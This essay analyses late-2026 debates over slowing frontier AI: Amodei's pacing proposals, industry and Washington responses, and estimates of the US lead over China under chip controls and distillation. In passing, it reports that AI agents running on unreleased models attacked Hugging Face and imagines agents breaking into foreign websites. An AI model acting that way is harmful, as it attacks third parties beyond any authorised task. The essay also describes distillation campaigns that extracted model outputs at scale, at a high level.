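Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because, he wrote, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Other evidence supports this. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Second Thoughts described the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as setting the pace for the whole field. In mid-November, thezvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one broad index of ability and trailed it by three points on another.

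Export controls don't reduce competition among American AI companies, because they give none of them an advantage over the others. Suppose the United States leads China by nine months and Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI. If Anthropic alone delays everything by three months, OpenAI ends up a month ahead of it, and the American lead over China falls only to seven months, which is OpenAI's lead. If a law makes every American company wait three months, Anthropic stays two months ahead of OpenAI, and the American lead falls to six.

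A company that slows down alone loses its place but does little to delay dangerous systems, because its nearest rival builds them two months later. American developers can use their lead over China only if all the leading ones slow down together. Anthropic's six-week delay came mostly out of its own lead over OpenAI and Google, which the chip controls had not given it.

Amodei suggested at Davos that companies could in principle slow down by agreement. In September he still wanted them to set voluntary standards while the law caught up, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists his competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporters, and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators too.

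But agreements between competitors to limit what they produce can break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026), published in November, advises companies that want to coordinate.

Companies would also need to agree on what they were limiting. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. OpenAI has since published how the "perplexity" of its models, a score for how badly they predict text, had improved over time, and asked other companies to publish theirs as a way of tracking the pace, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders also proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

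Meanwhile the companies kept releasing models. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* counts at least 10 to 12 new or updated models and variants from the large American developers in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI released a competing model minutes later. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," an Anthropic product manager told CNBC. The releases show that none of the companies was willing to leave the market to the others for long, but not that they ignored the proposal, because they had probably trained most of these models before September.

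In November, Amodei concluded that only a law could make every company comply, as he had told ChinaTalk in 2025. He called his five principles an "early outline", and they were meant for a Congress that would not convene until January 2027. The three chip bills he supported were already in the final defence package, so Congress was much closer to protecting the lead than to requiring companies to use it.

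### The answer from Washington

President Trump rejected the September proposal within days because he thought the United States had to keep its advantage over China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued that if Amodei really believed AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Sacks has put the American lead at six to nine months. "So really, every month counts," he said, as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

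Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, also sided with Trump. All three men treat any shortening of the lead as a loss, while Amodei values the lead partly because it can be shortened. Evidence about the length of the lead cannot settle this disagreement, because someone who thinks AI is about as dangerous as other software has no reason to give up any of the lead, however long it is.

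The administration was also less strict than Amodei about the controls meant to create the lead. It allowed H200 sales and, NDTV notes, held back from harsher measures against smuggling and distillation, partly because China could retaliate by restricting rare earths. A president who believed that every month counted had reason to refuse those sales. By the simple lag formula, the H200s that BIS approved would have shortened the US lead, if all had arrived, by about as much as Anthropic's six-week delay would have if every American company had also delayed.

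Trump accepted part of the programme. In late September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that did not commit anyone to slow down. Amodei welcomed it for supporting steps similar to embedded evaluators.

Amodei's answer to Sacks's taunt is that the danger depends on who builds AI and how, and is not a fixed probability like a roll of the dice. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Sacks also preferred to rely on product liability, the law that lets injured people sue a manufacturer. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and thezvi agrees that lawsuits alone don't give companies the right incentives. Courts can award damages only after harm has happened, which is little help with the catastrophes Amodei has in mind.

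### Do the proposals protect the incumbents?

Other critics saw the proposals as a way for the leading companies to keep their position. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, said that rules for developers who can afford large legal teams would let the incumbents write them and then "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase. He added that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Mark Zuckerberg told the companies to police themselves without a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed to slow it down.

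Some of this is fair, because a leading company gains from any rule that keeps its competitors where they are. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from investors 11 days before the November essay. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

The rules in the June proposal would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, so a start-up that makes video tools would be exempt unless it began to train very large models. In June Amodei also proposed checks on officials, by limiting the government's blocking power to the four named dangers and adding safeguards against political favouritism. Karpf's objection is really to self-regulation, and Amodei himself wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

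The waiting period could even hurt the leading company. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only models that advance the frontier. If Congress limited the 60-to-90-day wait in the same way, the leader would have to wait after each new model, while a competitor that was catching up would not. The gap between American companies would narrow, and Chinese developers, who are not bound by American law, would also gain ground.

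### Safety critics who want more

People who share Amodei's fears have mostly complained that he asks for too little. Tech Trenches compares the 14-day rule to a file of written instructions that nobody enforces, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and which would make models more capable. In June, Anthropic had offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept". The November delay improved on that offer by not depending on anyone else, but Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

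thezvi supports all five principles and doubts that they would have much force. It worries that companies could satisfy a law on risk reports without being honest in them, and says that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and keeps another for its real decisions. Embedded evaluators were the most concrete promise of September. By thezvi's account, Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, but without the full access of an employee, because they also have trade secrets to protect. If pacing ever becomes a rule, those evaluators are the people who would have to confirm that a company is keeping to it.

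In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *AI #191*, thezvi calls the bill similar to the FRONTIER Act, another AI bill, but weaker. thezvi also writes that the company's first attempts to explain itself made the situation seem worse, and that Amodei's later response was better.

thezvi thinks the deeper problem is Anthropic's theory of how it does good, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". In this theory, a leading company can show that careful practices are possible, and competitors then copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that a company has the most influence when it leads, but that leading speeds everyone up. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to do the right thing. thezvi replies that the safety practices at the "top" are still woefully inadequate, so they don't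 justify the race to build stronger AI.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that careful companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on China, and it would no longer apply if China paused too. thezvi has asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined.

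## What slowing down would cost, and whether China would slow too

If every country paused together, the United States would keep its lead over China. If only American developers slowed down, what the United States lost would depend on how far ahead they are and how much Chinese developers gain by following close behind. Most estimates from late 2026 put the best Chinese models six or seven months behind. In December, ChinaTalk estimated how a slowdown might change that gap and concluded that slowing down would threaten the American lead less than many people think.

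### A lead of six or seven months

80,000 Hours defines the lead by test scores. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models do about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI finds an average gap of about seven months. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations, where he is a fellow, that a joint assessment by the American and British governments put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of K3, claims the model is comparable to the best American models.

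Epoch AI measures the lead by models' release dates. ChinaTalk argues that this understates it, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush to release theirs. ChinaTalk would add two months, for a total of nine. Amodei's upper figure of 12 months and the 12 to 18 months in the account of DeepSeek's fundraising meeting are both longer. But a long lead helped both their cases, since Amodei was arguing that it left room for precautions and DeepSeek was asking for money to close it.

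### What Chinese developers gain by following

The test scores show how far behind Chinese developers are when they can learn from American models. ChinaTalk also addressed how far behind they would be without those models, drawing mostly on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

According to IFP, the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. It estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk adds those six and a half months to the measured gap of about seven, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation.

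IFP's first step is consistent with the simple lag formula. A 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lag if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, which is within the range that published growth rates suggest. The second step is much less certain. ChinaTalk calls the evidence for it scarce, and the main example is DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1.

ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than distillation alone. Leading developers pay high prices for new training data and for practice environments, which set a model tasks and score its attempts. Sellers often cut their prices months later, so a company that waits can get the same training for perhaps a tenth of the price and spend the savings elsewhere. It also learns which research ideas worked. If drafting is worth more than six and a half months, and the unreleased models add two, the gap without drafting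 is more than 15 months, so ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months is too low by its own reasoning.

Chinese developers might also need less help than this if they used their chips more efficiently than American developers do. But ChinaTalk reports that Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect companies short of compute to find better methods faster, because companies with more compute can run more experiments.

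Distillation seems to matter most in coding. According to Anthropic, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns it disclosed in February. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. A later campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges.

American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect extraction. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. But customers who use a model for coding still see its actions and code, and can check the code by running it. Chinese resellers also offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. If the crackdown held, the lead would grow, without new chip controls, towards the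 13 or 14 months.

### What each kind of slowdown would cost

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, American companies accept limits on their compute or on using AI to automate AI research. In the second, they keep building but wait longer before releasing each model.

A limit on compute would shrink the American lead by less than it might seem, because each step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. ChinaTalk expects a limit to use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. At the 13-fold growth rate, the lag formula roughly implies that American companies would fall back by a little over three months, about half the measured lead, if they gave up half their compute. If their compute were instead frozen for a year while China's kept growing, they would lose between four and six and a half months, depending on whether American compute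 would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold or fourfold. The real loss would be somewhat smaller, because Chinese developers would have less to copy during the freeze.

These calculations assume that the chips American companies give up do not reach Chinese companies. If Nvidia's biggest customers bought less, it would have more chips to sell to others, and data centres abroad could buy the surplus and rent it to Chinese developers. This kind of slowdown therefore needs effective export controls even more than the current race does.

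The effect of limiting automated research is harder to estimate. If AI accounts for 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's speed, as METR estimated, the company would move at 1.2 times its old speed without that help. It would lose almost five months a year to a rival that kept the faster pace, but it would still pull away from a rival that had never sped up. The size of the setback therefore depends on how far Chinese developers have automated their own research. ChinaTalk gives a reason for concern, since AI research is mostly software work and Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding.

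Longer waits before release seem to harm the American lead least. Suppose American companies held back every new model six months longer than they do now. Their unreleased models would keep improving, so the true gap would not shrink. The public gap could shrink from seven months to one if Chinese developers kept their current pace, but they learn from public models and would have no new ones to learn from for those six months. If learning from those models saves them about six months, they would fall back by roughly that much, and the public gap would return to about seven months. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to sustain the true gap and perhaps widen it.

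This argument depends on how much Chinese developers learn from new American releases and how soon that learning would stop, and neither is well measured. If the learning puts them ahead by two months rather than six, the same delay would bring them within three months of the best public model. They may also still have much to learn from models already on sale, and a delay would not stop weights from being stolen or ideas from spreading by conversation.

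The bigger limitation, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, is that delaying a release does not slow the growth of capabilities. A delay helps with misuse by customers, but it does much less about the danger that prompted Amodei to write in September, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI had not released.

American companies would also lose sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese rivals would get all of that money. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that the American share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year. Those customers were looking for a low price, and DeepSeek charges $0.14 for input text that costs $5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. China's six leading AI companies together still earn only about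 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours, so the highest-paying customers have mostly stayed with American companies.

### A budget of seven weeks

In Amodei's 2025 example, a quarter of a 24-month lead, or six months, goes to safety. A quarter of the lead that American developers had in late 2026 is about seven weeks.

| Lead | Length | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's example | 24 months | 6 months |
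| If China could not follow closely (ChinaTalk) | 13 to 14 months | 14 to 15 weeks |
| Counting unreleased American models (ChinaTalk) | about 9 months | about 10 weeks |
| Released models | 6 to 7 months | about 7 weeks |

If every American company matched Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, they would use almost all of the smallest budget. If they all stopped for 90 days, they would use nearly half their lead over China.

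Companies that pause training may regain part of the lead they lose. If the lead comes mainly from having more chips, a pause doesn't remove it, provided that companies keep buying chips. They would restart with more compute than they had when they stopped. But they would still have missed the experiments they skipped, and large training runs take months however many chips a company has. So a seven-week pause might shorten the lead by somewhat less than seven weeks.

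### If the controls tighten or leak

The remote-access rule of 16 November 2026 is the largest recent change to the controls. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute that month. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third, and the figure fell mainly because ChinaTalk had built a new estimation model. IFP's figure is nearly a quarter. But rented chips sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made ones, so they account for about a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models, the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s.

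ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect as compute delay, which is how many months later Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute than they would have without the rule. Every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The rule would have to stop more than half of rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the title.

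Delaying Chinese compute by a month adds less than a month to the lead, because Chinese methods keep improving in the meantime. If Chinese compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for chip sales worldwide, each month of delay adds about 11 days. The table below uses that conversion and assumes that drafting cancels half of any added lead, as IFP estimates it has done so far.

| Rented compute the rule stops | Compute delay by end of 2028 | Lead with drafting (a quarter of it) | Lead without drafting (a quarter of it) |
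|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.5 months (7 weeks) | 13.5 months (15 weeks) |
| Half | just over 5 months | 7.5 months (8 weeks) | 15.5 months (17 weeks) |
| All | just over 10 months | 8.5 months (9 weeks) | 17.5 months (19 weeks) |

Even in the most favourable case, the lead is well short of the 24 months in Amodei's example. Ending drafting would add seven to nine months, while ending every rental would add only two to four. On these numbers, keeping Chinese developers away from American models would extend the lead more than the November rule would, though the estimate for drafting is much less certain than the one for rentals.

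The rule could easily stop less than half. ChinaTalk notes that the company running the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor gets 69% of its revenue from one customer that runs a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. McGuire said the exemption for recommendation systems could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through" if BIS reads it broadly. As written, the rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* adds that middlemen might lease computers in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and that many H200s are said to be in storage in Hong Kong. Commerce must enforce the rule under a president who had just helped restore Huang to his job.

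But the controls tightened in other ways. According to licensing records that Mast published, ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have nearly doubled the rented total and, by the lag formula, shortened the lead by a little over a month. Oracle also cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent.

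Chinese companies have begun to report delays. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down, though saying so did not help the company with investors. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its computers abroad. It also cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's next flagship, due in November, might slip into 2027. The new rule is very unlikely to have caused the first part of that delay, because existing providers had until February to get permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the crackdown on distillation to affect Chinese developers first, and the loss of rented compute to matter later, when they pretrain their next flagship models.

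### How Chinese commentators read the September essay

All these costs would fall if China slowed down too. Amodei wrote that the third step of his September plan, an agreement with authoritarian governments, would need China's participation. In the same essay he predicted that the restrictions he wanted on Chinese developers would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, answered Amodei's essay within days, and Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) reprinted the response. The telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang called the essay contradictory because Amodei admits a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while calling for restrictions meant to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to Anthropic's commercial position, since open Chinese models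 compete with its closed ones on price and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies gain in the short term from making AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is.

A second article, also carried in Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), treats the positions of Amodei and his opponents in Washington as two versions of one policy. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". The Brussels Times reported that the Foreign Ministry called Amodei's essay fearmongering.

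Global Times chooses experts who agree with the government, so these articles are good evidence of Beijing's public position but not of what it would agree to in private. Anthropic's American critics share the articles' complaint about commercial motives. Xiang's point is harder to dismiss, because Amodei's essay does ask for China's help with the third step after several years of making China weaker.

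### Why a country in second place might refuse

*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Even an equal slowdown would keep it there. If Chinese developers are six and a half months behind and both countries drop to half speed, the Chinese will need 13 months to reach the point where the Americans are now, which doubles the lag.

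China also has reasons to expect its position to improve. The Brussels Times argues that China is closing the gap in models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a slowdown now would limit China just as those advantages begin to matter. Qian thinks people overrate the electricity advantage, since most of the power goes to industry. But Beijing will decide based on its own forecast, and if it believes China is catching up, it has little reason to slow down.

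Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal. For the threat to work, China would have to expect to fall further behind if it refused and at least to stop losing ground if it agreed. Before Trump's visit to Beijing earlier in 2026, a Townhall columnist similarly argued for using American control over the inputs China needs, but for a narrower deal that would limit weapons uses and runaway AI and leave competition open in everything else.

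Whether chips provide that kind of leverage depends on how badly China needs them. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* borrows a test from political scientist William Norris, who thinks economic pressure works only under certain conditions. One is that the country applying it needs the trade less than the target does. Another is inelasticity, which for chips would mean Chinese companies cannot easily find a substitute. By that test, the H200 is weak leverage, because Beijing held back purchases that Washington had approved. Rented compute is stronger leverage if Moonshot's releases really would take twice as long without it. China also has leverage in rare earths.

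China Focus is optimistic that a rule negotiated soon would bind, because model training, unlike shipping, has not developed a dense network of subsidiaries and joint ventures. The data centres in Johor and the Megaspeed case suggest that such a network already exists.

Chip controls work as a bargaining tool only if Washington is willing to loosen them. If it intends to keep them whatever China does, they give China no reason to agree to slow down. L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that US officials say the controls are not up for negotiation. The defence bill would make them harder to trade away, because a president could not offer to sell Blackwell chips while the law forbade it. Amodei supports the bill, which would protect the US lead, but he also wants an eventual agreement with China, and the bill would limit what Washington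 could offer for one.

Loosening the controls in return for a slowdown would also be risky, because Chinese developers could resume training at any time and the United States could not take back the chips. The United States would need a way to check that China was complying, and the two governments have not yet agreed on when to tell each other about an accident.

### The dialogue of autumn 2026

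Trump and Xi did agree to talk. After Xi visited Washington in September, both governments published statements promising to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The plan contains no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

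Even the incident channel needs a lot of groundwork. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules making AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. He thinks one likely trigger for using the channel is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. McGuire said the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

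The November chip rule did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting. The administration issued it hours before Trump and Bessent left for Asia, where Bessent was to discuss AI safety with Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule ran counter to the leaders' understandings, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Two days later the leaders met, and Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

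After the trip, Bessent said in an interview that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military action (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The controls did not prevent a narrow agreement on military decisions, which did not require either country to give up progress in AI, as a slowdown would. They may have prevented a broader agreement, but there is little sign that either side wanted one. Trump had rejected a slowdown at home, and China says it is not trying to build superintelligence, only specialised systems for industry.

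### Whether seeking dominance raises the danger

Some critics, including Tegmark and the Cairo Review, think that trying to stay ahead makes the United States less safe. On this view, a country that expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage has a reason to hurry, take risks in testing and steal what it cannot buy, and it becomes more dangerous as the rival's lead grows.

Anthropic replies that a narrow lead is the greater danger, and it wants a commanding lead partly to avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" race. McGuire's remark about China's belief that it can catch up supports this, since a wider gap might persuade Beijing that racing is hopeless. But a wider gap might also make Beijing race harder. The gap has stayed within several months since early 2025, so nobody has seen how China would behave if it were two years behind.

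Some of the behaviour critics predict is already visible, though the controls are not its only cause. Chinese developers tend to release models quickly, but the smaller ones do so partly because they are unprofitable and need new models to raise money. Cutting off their rented chips would increase that pressure, and the Morningstar analyst Ivan Su calls stalling out "an existential risk" for them. ChinaTalk asks whether Chinese developers will now try harder to steal model weights or learn about new methods from American companies. It still supports the November rule, but thinks the rule means American companies need better security.
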